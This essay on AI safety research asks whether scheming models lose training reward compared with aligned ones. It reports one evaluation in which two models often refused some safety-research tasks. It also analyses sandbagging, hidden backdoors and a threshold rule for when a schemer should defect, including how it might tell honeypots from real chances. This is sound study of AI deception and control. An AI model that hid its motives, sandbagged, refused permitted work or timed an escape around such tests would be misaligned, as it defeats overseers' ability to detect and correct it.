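# Reward differences between schemers and aligned models in training without exploits

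## The models being compared and what a reward tie means

AI developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt earns a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the model did and gives no direct information about why. A model with goals of its own could therefore behave well throughout training to protect those goals, then pursue them later, once it has the power to. AI safety researchers call such a model a schemer. How likely training is to produce one depends partly on whether scheming lowers the reward. If a model cannot raise its score by cheating, it is natural to assume that a schemer and a well-meaning model do the same work and earn the same score.

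A developer asks for a function that reads a list of meetings and merges any that overlap. Forty tests each run the function on a different list, and the correct results are counted. The solution is short. It sorts the meetings by start time, then goes through them in order and joins each meeting to the previous one if they overlap. Three models write this function, line for line the same, and each passes all forty tests. The first wrote it because the developer needs software that works. The second wrote it because it wants the high score that comes from passing tests. The third wants influence over events long after the job ends, and it wrote a working function because it has worked out that developers retrain or shelve models that score badly.

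### Rewards, graders and episodes

The grader is whatever produces the score, which is called the reward. It can be a set of tests, as here, a human rater, a reward model (a second AI model that predicts how humans would rate an answer), or a mixture of these. Gradient descent, the procedure that makes the adjustment, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time to make well-rewarded actions more probable. This procedure does not itself add a desire for reward to the model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats the claim that training would produce a model that wants reward as a hypothesis that needs its own argument, because an update makes certain actions more likely without settling which internal objectives produce them.

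An episode is a stretch of behaviour whose actions share one reward. For the meeting function, the episode is everything the model writes between reading the request and submitting the code. Episodes don't have to match conversations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from an AI safety research group, gives the example of a model that does a task and then checks its work for mistakes. If the check gets its own reward, it is a separate episode.

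Developers can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes a toy problem in which an agent chooses, each day, between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day were a separate episode, training would teach the agent to take the point, and basic policy-gradient methods do teach that. But under some settings, Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, produced an agent that gave the points away about 90 percent of the time. Training had taught the agent to favor rewards that came after the experimenters' intended episode had ended. This matters here because a schemer's goal also concerns what happens after the episode.

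### Three motives behind the same code

An aligned model does the task because it wants what the developer intended. Carlsmith's nearest category is the "training saint", a model that pursues what training rewards without aiming at the reward process itself. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the saint wants gold coins. A saint is therefore aligned only if training rewards what the developer intended.

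Carlsmith has a separate category, the "misgeneralized non-training-gamer", for a model whose goal differs somewhat from the intended one. If coins were the only gold objects in training, a model could learn to want gold objects in general. It would collect exactly as many coins as the saint in training, but would go for gold cupcakes in a room where those were easier to reach. A similar coding model might want compact code, which in most tasks is also correct code. A broadly aligned model can have a small error of this type, called a value departure, and still count as broadly aligned.

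A reward seeker (Carlsmith's "reward-on-the-episode seeker") wants reward on the current episode for its own sake and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A schemer seeks the same reward as a means to power after the episode, for itself or for other AI systems. Both are training-gaming, meaning they understand how their training works and aim at the reward. The difference between them shows up outside ordinary tasks. For example, in what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container. A reward seeker that believes the offer should set its own reward to the maximum, whatever the developers do afterwards. A schemer has reason to decline and keep hiding its aims.

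Scheming has more preconditions than reward seeking. Carlsmith lists three: the model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, it must care about consequences beyond the episode, and it must conclude that earning reward now will give it, or other AIs, more power later. The usual argument for the third is goal-guarding. Gradient descent changes models that score badly, perhaps including their goals, so a model that wants to keep its goals has a reason to score well. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably, because gradient descent keeps adjusting even a model that scores well. Taking such doubts into account, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human-level model that developers train by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith says this estimate is based on intuition.

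Real models will probably mix these motives, caring somewhat about users, somewhat about reward and somewhat about other things. Carlsmith reasons about pure types and hopes that the results carry over to the corresponding part of a mixture. Any comparison of rewards between pure types depends on the same assumption if it is to apply to real models.

### What removing exploits does

An exploit is a way to get high reward without doing what the developer intended. The meeting example would contain one if three of the forty tests listed a wrong answer. A correct function would then pass 37 tests, while a function with three special cases to match the wrong answers would pass all 40. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the aligned model would get 0.925, and the reward seeker and the schemer would each get 1. Training would then work against the aligned model, because its reward would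 be 0.075 lower.

An ungameable environment is a training environment with no exploit that the model in training could find and use. The definition is relative to the model, for good reason. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out an absolute notion. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, with $J$ for expected return and $\pi, \pi'$ for any two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the set under consideration:

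$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \geq J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Skalse and colleagues proved that leaving some terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually fails to produce such a proxy.

Experiments with language models are hardly more reassuring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games, each with a structural loophole that models often learned to use without being told to. Designers also overlook loopholes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes a coding environment with many tests that the model could neither overwrite nor special-case. The environment's builders expected cheating to take real reasoning each time, but the model found a single trick that bypassed the whole testing system. An environment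 that one model cannot game can therefore still be gamed by its successor. The case without exploits is an idealisation that isolates whatever difference in reward would remain under better tests.

Suppose the models are equally capable, and let $R^*$ be the highest expected reward that a model of that capability can earn. Once the three faulty tests are repaired, there are no exploits, so only the intended behaviour earns $R^*$. The aligned model behaves as intended because that is its goal, the reward seeker because doing so earns the most reward, and the schemer because it needs reward to gain power later. All three therefore earn $R^*$. This is a reward tie, meaning that models with different motives have equal expected training reward.

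The argument assumes that a motive affects reward only through the action it selects, and that all three motives select the same action. Neither assumption is obviously true. Where one fails, a residual gap remains, meaning a difference in expected reward between two kinds of model when no exploit exists. For the aligned model and the schemer it is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{aligned}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{schemer}}],$$

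which is positive when the aligned model earns more. An exact tie means $\Delta = 0$, a strong thing to assert about two systems that compute different things on the way to their answers.

### Why a tie would matter

If models with different motives earn the same reward, something else determines which motive training produces. One candidate is the number of possible models with each motive. Carlsmith's counting argument starts from the observation that a very wide range of long-term goals would make scheming worthwhile, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Aligned models and reward seekers each need a fairly specific goal. Among models that score equally well, there are therefore, in this loose sense, more schemers that training could produce.

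Carlsmith gives the counting argument some weight but distrusts its strict version, because counting goals ignores how training selects among them. Suppose there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent could halve the candidates. A hundred steps of pressure against schemers would then cancel their numerical advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but the arithmetic still shows why an exact tie differs so much from a near one. At $\Delta = 0$, reward provides no pressure against schemers. A tiny gap may not provide any either, if it falls within the slack, the amount by which a model can fall short of maximum reward without training correcting it.

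Ties can also make the optimal policy sensitive to tiny changes in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the map from a reward function to its optimal policy can be discontinuous where several actions are equally good. Designers can use this sensitivity deliberately, for example by adding a small penalty for wordiness to break ties between solutions that would otherwise score the same. Xu also proved that entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping some randomness, removes the discontinuities but somewhat lowers the reward the policy earns on the task. These theorems concern optimal policies, and real training stops short of the optimum, so they are better evidence of the direction of an incentive than of how far a model would move.

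In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an exact tie by giving the same reward for always complying and for complying only when watched. They found that the traits a model started with influenced which of the two it learned.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general framework for this kind of question. It defines cognitive patterns as computations inside a model that influence its actions. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a pattern that reaches for trash whenever trash comes into view. If reaching for trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the pattern and so gives it more influence over later behaviour. A motivation is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. Predicting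 which motivations a model ends up with requires knowing each motivation's fitness, which is how much the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. It also requires knowing the implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes some motivations likelier than others.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the fitness part as a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions determine which tests pass, including erroneous ones, and what score a reward model gives. The test results and score combine into the episode's reward. Higher reward gives the motivation behind those actions more influence in deployment, when the model does real work. That influence in turn leads to outcomes such as long-run power or, for a model with unusual preferences, more paperclips. A motivation is fit if competently pursuing its target also increases its influence in deployment.

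Some models want an outcome that doesn't itself affect the reward used in training. Whether training strengthens that motivation depends on the options available to the model. For example, a model that wants a high number in the reward log could edit the log, but this wouldn't raise the reward used in training, so training wouldn't strengthen the motivation. If its best option is to pass the tests, both numbers rise and training does strengthen it.

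Three families of models are maximally fit in this graph. Fitness-seekers, which include reward seekers, want influence in deployment itself or something closely upstream of it. Schemers want something downstream of that influence and need the influence to get it. Optimal kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model elsewhere, that together happen to earn maximum reward on the training tasks. Kludges do worse in unfamiliar environments where none of their drives applies but the model knows what would earn reward. Training in those environments strengthens the more general motives.

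Mallen and Shlegeris also qualify the schemers' place in the list. A schemer may have reason to copy its weights out of the company's control or to underperform deliberately on safety research, and doing so can reduce its influence. Redwood Research therefore describes the three families as only approximately maximal in fitness, which leaves room for a residual gap.

An aligned model reaches maximum fitness only where the reward matches what developers intend. A model that wants the correct tests to pass falls short whenever it could earn more by also passing the erroneous ones and producing whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers can close this gap by fixing the reward, or by rewording the training instructions so that they ask for the behaviour that earns reward, a technique called inoculation prompting. Assuming an ungameable environment removes most of the gap, so the aligned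 model earns as much reward as the other models, or nearly as much, but no more.

Which model training produces then depends on the priors, and these favour different models. Habits from pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate human text, persist through later training and may favour the intended motivation if text about it makes it salient. Counting favours schemers over reward seekers. Simplicity may favour both of them over kludges, since one goal covers every context. Speed favours reward seekers over schemers, because a reward seeker doesn't have to work out that reward serves a distant goal. Redwood Research adds that a schemer carries a conditional rule, roughly "seek reward only while this serves the long-term goal", and that the condition never makes a difference in training. The unused circuitry for it might atrophy, leaving a reward seeker. Neither essay estimates how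 much each consideration matters, and doing so would probably take experiments.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the framework leaves out some influences on a model's motives. One is that companies also test their models, reject some and change the training, which selects against the motives that the tests catch and possibly in favour of schemers good enough to pass. Another is chance events early in training. A model that is penalised a few times for some trick at the start may never try it again, even where a subtler version would be rewarded. Both omissions limit how much reward can explain about a finished model's motives, but they don't affect the narrower question of whether the rewards are equal.

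### Effects on reward and other selection pressures

Carlsmith distinguishes between a property that changes how much reward a model earns and one that training favours independently of reward. The list of implicit priors blurs this distinction. Simplicity could be either. A schemer might have a simpler goal than an aligned model, store it in fewer parameters, and use the spare parameters to do the task better, in which case simplicity contributes to reward. Or both models might earn the same reward, and gradient descent might favour the simpler one anyway. Simplicity is then an extra criterion, part of what machine learning researchers call inductive bias.

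Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued to Carlsmith that comparing rewards at a fixed inductive bias and comparing biases at a fixed reward are two views of one question. Carlsmith was not convinced. He gave the analogy of a buyer who searches hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences, and argued that anyone predicting the purchase should look at prices first. That is sensible when prices differ, but if two houses cost exactly the same, the choice depends entirely on the other preferences. It is therefore worth knowing how large the remaining reward gap between schemers and aligned models is before arguing about inductive bias.

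The reward gap belongs entirely to the first of Carlsmith's frames, contributions to reward. A schemer's extra reasoning, which makes it slower, counts towards the gap if it uses up capacity that the meeting function needed, but not if gradient descent merely favors shorter computations.

Five things could create a reward gap between schemers and aligned models, and the gap's sign depends on their combined effect. A schemer may have less capacity for the task because of overhead, the extra reasoning it does that doesn't help with the task. Early undermining, meaning acts during training or ordinary use that serve a schemer's later goals, may reduce its reward or put reward at risk. A model that tries to work out its grader's preferences may lose reward by misjudging them, or gain some by judging them well where the task is ambiguous. A value departure may lead a broadly aligned model to act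 slightly differently from what training rewards. Finally, the different kinds of model may learn at different speeds, so that one trails another partway through training even if both would end at the same maximum reward.

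## Reward lost to reasoning about long-term goals

A model that writes the meeting function as a step towards power has more to think about than one whose only goal is a working function. If the extra thinking takes up capacity that the code needed, the code will sometimes be worse and the schemer will earn less reward on average. Carlsmith calls this the speed argument. It is the main argument against schemers he knows of that considers only the finished model, not how training produced it.

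### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith lists three things that a schemer thinks about and other models don't: whether to play along with training, whether the time has come to defect, and, if it wants to do more than wait, how to undermine human control before it defects.

To decide to play along, a schemer has to reason back from a distant goal to the task at hand. A model that wants to make paperclips has to conclude that a good score on the meeting function will help it do so, which depends on whether scoring well protects its goals and whether it will ever have a real chance at power. To check for a chance to defect, the model has to judge whether it could escape or take over now, knowing that developers may have staged the opportunity to catch it. Early undermining takes the most planning. A schemer that hides a backdoor in its code has to design the backdoor, make sure a reviewer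 won't find it, and prepare an innocent explanation that fits everything else it has said. The undermining itself may also lower the reward directly, which is a separate loss from that caused by the reasoning.

A model has to repeat only some of this thinking on each task. The conclusion "do well in training" is always the same, so the model can reach it once and store it. It has to repeat its checks, because a new tool or a gap in the monitoring could change the answer. Plans for undermining depend on the particular code or research, so the model has to work out each one separately.

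An aligned model does none of this reasoning, but it may have other overhead, such as considering whether a request could harm someone. The remaining gap in reward therefore depends on how much more overhead the schemer has.

### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith's estimate concerns a feedforward network, which passes an input through its layers once to produce an output. Suppose it has 1,000 layers and room for fewer than 10,000 serial steps, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before. Suppose also that deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, and that the model doesn't start working towards reward until it has finished. The decision then uses about

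$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

of the computation that could have gone into the task. Checks for a chance to defect would come on top.

A schemer may also have a few more parameters (weights) to spare for the task, because training can settle on the simplest of the many goals that would motivate scheming. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* estimates an upper limit on this saving for a model with a trillion parameters, assuming that at most 1 percent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would therefore save at most about 0.0001 percent of the model's parameters.

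Even this estimate overstates the schemer's advantage. A model that plays along with training needs to have the concepts of honesty and reward anyway, so its goal needs only something like a pointer to a concept it already has. Pointing to one of $2^{50}$ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal would save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. The reasoning that scheming requires might also need extra parameters, which would reduce the saving.

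Carlsmith concluded that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, but described the calculation as initial and hazy. The calculation assumes that the ten steps delay everything else. A real network does many things in parallel, so it could work out that it should play along while still reading the request, without losing time. A model with memory could reuse the conclusion from an earlier episode instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith was also unsure how the figures apply to models with more recurrent processing, which feed their own results back in and so get more than one pass.

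If the steps do delay the task, 0.1 percent is the low end of the share, because the decision takes at least ten steps and the model has at most 10,000. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers. At ten steps per layer, it would have 1,200 steps, and a ten-step decision would use 0.8 percent of them.

### From compute to reward

The percentage of reward lost can differ from the 0.1 percent of compute lost, because it depends on how hard the task is for the model. On the meeting function, the model would probably lose no reward, because the solution is short and any capable model could write it with less compute. The loss comes from tasks near the limit of what the model can do, where slightly less thinking turns a pass into a fail.

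A simple assumption gives a number. Say that each doubling of reasoning raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0. If the aligned model has 0.1 percent more reasoning available for the task, its advantage is

$$\Delta_{\text{overhead}} \approx 0.05 \times \log_2(1.001) \approx 0.00007.$$

The schemer fails about seven more times per 100,000 attempts than the aligned model, which is about a fourteenth of the 0.001 difference one might infer from the compute figure.

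The same method can estimate how much reward the schemer gains from having a simpler goal. If doubling the number of parameters also added 5 points, saving 0.0001 percent of the parameters would increase the schemer's reward by about 0.00000007. For this gain to offset the reward lost to the extra reasoning, doubling the parameters would have to add about a thousand times as much reward as doubling the reasoning.

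Five points per doubling is a round number, and measured rates vary widely. The measurements count reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model writes before it answers, so they are only a rough guide to steps inside a network. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) used 15 hard coding tasks. Raising the average reasoning length from 1,406 tokens to 4,137 increased the number of tasks solved from 11 to 13, but that is a difference of two tasks in a single run. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested four model families on multiple-choice questions and found much smaller gains, between 0.48 and 2.10 points for an eightfold increase in the reasoning budget, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, two standard sets of mathematics problems, was essentially flat from the smallest budget tested,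 256 tokens, upwards.

| Source of the rate | Points gained per doubling | Reward lost to 0.1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 5 | 0.00007 |
| *Interaction Scaling* | about 8.6 | 0.00012 |
| *ReasonLab* | 0.16 to 0.70 | 0.000002 to 0.00001 |
| *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* | about 0 | about 0 |

On routine tasks, then, the overhead probably costs much less than 0.00007, and on hard ones perhaps twice as much.

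### Models that reason in text

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, and each token gets its own pass through the network. The overhead of reasoning about long-term goals is therefore mostly the extra tokens it takes, although a schemer might keep some of this reasoning out of the text.

If a model may write at most $N$ tokens and spends $k$ of them on scheming, it has $N-k$ left for the task. At 5 points per doubling, it loses

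$$\Delta_{\text{overhead}} \approx 0.05 \times \log_2\frac{N}{N-k}.$$

Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens and the schemer uses 20 to reason that good work now will protect its goals. It has 1 percent fewer tokens for the task and loses about 0.0007 of reward. If it uses 200 tokens to consider whether the task is a trap, it loses about 0.008, roughly a hundred times the loss for the feedforward network. On a long task with a limit of 100,000 tokens, the same 200 tokens would reduce reward by only about 0.00014. But long tasks may need repeated checks. A 20-token check before each of 50 actions would use 1,000 tokens and bring the loss back to 0.0007.

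The loss also depends on whether the displaced tokens would have come early or late in the reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that, for R1-32B, each 500 early tokens added 3.2 percent to accuracy. If those are percentage points, a 20-token reminder that displaced early tokens would lower accuracy by about 0.13 percentage points. Beyond 12,000 tokens, further reasoning reduced accuracy, so a reminder that displaced some of it would not lower accuracy and might raise it.

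These losses occur only when the model uses up its token budget. A model that would otherwise have stopped well short of its budget can write 200 tokens about power and still write every token the task needs. At the medium setting in *ReasonLab*, models used only 7 to 20 percent of their budget. In such cases, the extra reasoning doesn't reduce reward unless developers penalize length.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an essay that responds to Carlsmith's report, also doubts that speed matters much here. It proposes starting with a model whose reasoning opens with a short passage of scheming, then giving it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero had. The essay puts the chance that the scheming would survive, even under a mild length penalty, at 75 percent, partly because of slack in training and partly because this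 kind of training explores alternatives poorly. It also reports that current models' written reasoning shows no scheming in ordinary training environments. It attributes this mainly to the human text the models learned from, which seldom features helpful problem-solvers with a secret plan, and only slightly to pressure against extra words.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove reasoning about training. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. This is weak evidence about a schemer's extra reasoning, because thinking about the grader can increase reward during the episode, unlike thinking about gaining power after the episode ends.

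### Whether scheming is easy

The people most worried about schemers tend to think that the extra reasoning is easy. On their view, a model only has to notice that it will do better by its goals if it avoids modification now and gains power later, and that cooperating in training achieves this. They expect a sophisticated model to easily tell a real opportunity from a trap. They also think the model can avoid losing much reward to early undermining, because it can refrain unless supervision is too weak to penalize it much.

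Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to play along, less plausible for the checks, and least plausible for undermining, at least in models only somewhat better than humans. A schemer making these checks is like someone planning a coup in a police state, where the police control much of what people read and keep trying to trick them into joining fake coups. Waiting too long gives developers more time to make AI safe, perhaps with the schemer's help. But searching too hard for a chance to act takes thought away from the task, which training penalises.

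Deception seems to take extra reasoning. An innocent person can recall where they were on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent an answer and keep it consistent. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three models to role-play a truth-teller or a liar while answering 210 multiple-choice questions. Truthful answers took 10 percent fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma-4-e4b, 51 percent fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68 percent fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. The models' written reasoning suggests that lies took longer because the models sometimes identified the correct answer, ruled it out, and then had to choose among the three wrong ones.

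These differences are far larger than 0.1 percent, but they don't measure a schemer's overhead. The models may have spent the tokens working out what the role required, or reconciling it with their training to be honest. Morales and colleagues also tested a role that answers without regard for truth. Answering this way took about as many tokens as lying in two models and more in Qwen, even though it doesn't require suppressing the truth. More importantly, a schemer in an ungameable environment has no reason to lie about the task. It gives the same correct answer as the aligned model and hides only its motive.

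*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models become more honest the longer they reason, and suggested that small disturbances easily change a deceptive answer into an honest one. If hidden motives were unstable in the same way, a schemer would need extra effort to maintain them through a long task. The experiments were on deceptive answers, so they don't show whether hidden motives are also unstable.

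A schemer can also choose how much to check for opportunities. If it waits for one so obvious that it hardly needs to check, it can act exactly like a reward seeker until then and lose almost no reward. But such an opportunity may never come, or the schemer may already have helped developers close it off. The more patient the schemer, the less reward it loses. Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument from lost reward is stronger against schemers that start undermining their developers early, which are the more frightening kind.

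### Running on cached habits

A schemer could lose even less reward by not thinking about its long-term goal on most tasks. Sorting the meetings first and testing the empty list are good habits whatever the motive for writing the function. A schemer could rely on such habits and recall its goal only when it mattered. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* briefly notes that schemers can use fast habits suited to each context and still act like schemers in new situations. Redwood Research says that models that want reward for each individual action can similarly cache most of the reasoning, and need only behave as though they want the reward.

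A schemer could lose much less reward by reasoning about its long-term goal only rarely. If it spends 200 of its 2,000 tokens on that goal in one of every 1,000 episodes, rather than in every episode, its average loss falls from 0.008 to about 0.000008.

The model needs a mechanism that runs in every episode to detect when the goal matters and override its habits. This might still take little computation. Part of the network could detect unusual permissions or missing oversight while the rest works on the task. Such a detector would use some parameters but hardly any serial steps. A crude detector, though, would either miss real opportunities or trigger extensive reasoning about the goal during ordinary work.

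Carlsmith points out that storing a conclusion uses parameters, much as storing a goal does, so caching saves the schemer time but takes up room in the network. By the estimates above, the schemer still benefits overall, because the conclusion would occupy only a millionth of the model even if it took up as much room as the whole concept of honesty.

### What happens to unused machinery

Caching may cause a model to stop scheming. Once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour on its own, the long-term goal behind it no longer affects reward, so gradient descent might fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal. The more general atrophy argument is that mechanisms a schemer never uses in training may fade, leaving a reward seeker.

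However, if a circuit never changes what the model does and takes nothing from the task, reward neither strengthens nor weakens it, so any atrophy must have another cause. Regularization could be one. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and only weights that help to earn reward grow back. Later learning could also reuse the circuit's weights for something else. If the circuit does use capacity that the task needs, training on reward tends to remove it, but the pressure is only proportional to the very small losses above.

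Training could turn a schemer into a reward seeker, but Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, thinks it could especially easily produce a schemer with a different goal. As the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out, a schemer scores the same whether it wants paperclips or staples, so reward does nothing to keep its particular goal in place. Redwood Research describes another outcome, in which the schemer forgets why it wanted influence and goes on wanting it for its own sake. Such a model would give up reward to keep its influence, and would be harder to notice than a reward seeker.

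A schemer might try to protect its goal by making its performance depend on keeping that goal. It could adopt a rule such as "check that the goal is still paperclips, and fail the task if it isn't", so that any change to the goal would lower the reward. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, partly because training might delete the rule. The check would also add to the overhead.

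### Doing a task as a means

A schemer and an aligned model might differ in skill as well as in how much they have to think about. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a large payment at the end, which he will spend on his real passion, making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet that the one who loves stacking bricks is the better stacker, and calls this the "not your passion" argument.

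Whether it applies to AI depends on how a model's goals relate to its abilities. If one part of the network holds the goal and another handles general problem-solving, changing the goal doesn't affect the skill. In a messier model the two overlap. A coding model might dislike duplicated code and prefer short functions, and these tastes would be part of both its goals and its coding ability. It could then outperform a model that wants paperclips and has to reason that writing tidy code serves that goal. A reward seeker might have a similar advantage over a schemer, because its tastes and habits would concern reward directly.

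The human comparison probably exaggerates the effect. People have competing desires such as sleep and pleasure, and they care less about payments in the distant future, so they would struggle to stack bricks for a million years just for money. Even so, people with purely practical motives often work very effectively. Carlsmith calls the argument fairly speculative and puts little weight on it. He has no strong view on whether the effect exists in AI or is large enough to matter.

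Training could also give a schemer the same tastes. In Carlsmith's other brick-stacking story, an altruist takes the job to earn money to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever produced better stacking than expected. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the altruist would come to love the finer points of the work and feel revulsion at badly stacked bricks. A schemer in training is in a similar position, since reward strengthens the habits that produce good code, whatever the model's reason for writing it. Any advantage from liking the task would then shrink as training went on, and the schemer's original goal might fade too.

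## Reward lost by acting on long-term goals during training

Reasoning about a distant goal takes up a small part of a schemer's capacity, but acting on that goal can lose it the reward for a whole episode. Suppose a model abandons the meeting function to pursue what looks like a chance at power, but the chance is part of the training environment. The model fails all forty tests because it never wrote the function.

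Carlsmith points out that early undermining lowers reward by definition, to the extent that it departs from training-gaming. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest expected reward, which is the action a training-gaming model chooses. A schemer that chooses some other action $a$, because $a$ serves a later goal, loses

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a^*] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a].$$

This difference can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two actions earn the same reward. For example, two ways of sorting the meetings may be equally good, and a schemer could pick either without losing reward. But it gains little from that choice in an ungameable environment. A function with a hidden flaw that still earned full reward would be an exploit, which the environment is assumed not to have. In ordinary training, where graders overlook some flaws, a schemer might lose no reward by sabotaging the function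 this way.

A fully patient schemer avoids the loss because it chooses $a^*$ in every training episode. Carlsmith compares it to a spy in the Manhattan Project who does nothing except pretend to be loyal, and so can behave exactly like a loyal employee. A spy who sabotages the project has to do things that a loyal employee wouldn't.

Less patient schemers can lose reward by defecting too early, deliberately underperforming, or helping other episodes in ways that lower their reward in the current one. A schemer that defects too early has mistaken a training episode for a real opportunity. Deliberate underperformance may be a calculated sacrifice. A schemer that helps other episodes may understand its situation but care about more than the current reward.

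### When to defect

Suppose a schemer sees an apparent opportunity to escape human control and thinks it is real with probability $p$. If it is real, defecting leaves the schemer better off than waiting by an amount $G$. If it is a test, defecting leaves it worse off by $L$, because developers will probably retrain it or stop using it. Defecting is worthwhile if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

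If a schemer would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it should defect only when it is more than 90 percent sure of success. A schemer that expects better chances later has a high confidence threshold, since it gains little by acting now and risks losing those chances. A schemer that expects developers to replace it next month has less to lose, so its threshold may be low.

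Real opportunities are probably much rarer than apparent ones, so it is hard to become 90 percent confident that an opportunity is real. If one apparent opportunity in 1,000 is real, evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real case than in a test raises the probability only to about 9 percent. Reaching 90 percent requires evidence that is about 9,000 times more likely in a real case.

A schemer can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but it then misses more real chances. How many more depends on how well it can tell real chances from tests. For example, suppose it scores each situation on how real it looks. The scores for tests and for real chances follow bell curves of equal width, with real chances scoring two standard deviations higher on average. Suppose also that one training episode in 50 contains an apparent opportunity, and that a false alarm reduces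 the reward from 1 to 0.

| Tests mistaken for real chances | Real chances taken | Average reward lost per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.00002 |

In the first row, the schemer defects by mistake in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and forfeits the full reward each time:

$$\Delta_{\text{defection}} = \frac{1}{50} \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.001.$$

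That is about fourteen times the loss estimated for ten steps of extra reasoning in a feedforward network. The most cautious schemer in the table loses a fiftieth as much, but it passes up 86 percent of its real chances. A schemer that couldn't tell tests from real chances at all would lose far more, about 0.013 on average, because it would have to fall for 64 percent of the tests to take 64 percent of its real chances.

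The rate of false alarms would probably fall during training. The schemer loses a whole reward with each one, so gradient descent would tend to make that action less likely in similar situations. The schemer might become more cautious, or it might lose the goal that led it to defect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that schemers could be trained away or withdrawn from use if they struggle to tell real opportunities from honeypots, which are opportunities that developers stage to see whether a model will misbehave.

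### Underperforming on purpose

A model may have strategic reasons to do badly in a safety test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions two: improving its chances of deployment, and avoiding further training that would change its capabilities or values. A schemer also has a reason to do poor work on safety research, since good work could help developers prevent a takeover.

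Underperformance reduces training reward only if the episode is used for training. If developers test a finished model for dangerous capabilities and don't train on the results, the model loses no reward by deliberately performing poorly. A schemer that mistook a training episode for such a test and underperformed would lose reward without gaining anything.

Suppose that 1 percent of training tasks involve safety research, and that a schemer lowers its success rate on them from 60 to 50 percent. Its average reward falls by

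$$0.01 \times (0.60 - 0.50) = 0.001.$$

This loss is as large as the loss from a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 episodes, although here the schemer hasn't misjudged its situation. It could keep losing this much reward for as long as it judged the sacrifice worthwhile and training didn't correct it.

There is little evidence that current models give up reward in training to act on long-term goals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with some of the work. In training, openly refusing a task could lose as much reward as deliberately failing it. An aligned model with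 scruples about a task might also refuse, which would narrow the reward gap between it and a schemer.

### Helping other episodes

A model might want reward for every copy of itself, or for every model that shares its weights, and not only for its current episode. Such a beyond-episode reward seeker is essentially a schemer whose long-term goal is reward. Carlsmith's toy agent acted this way when it gave points to the next day's agent.

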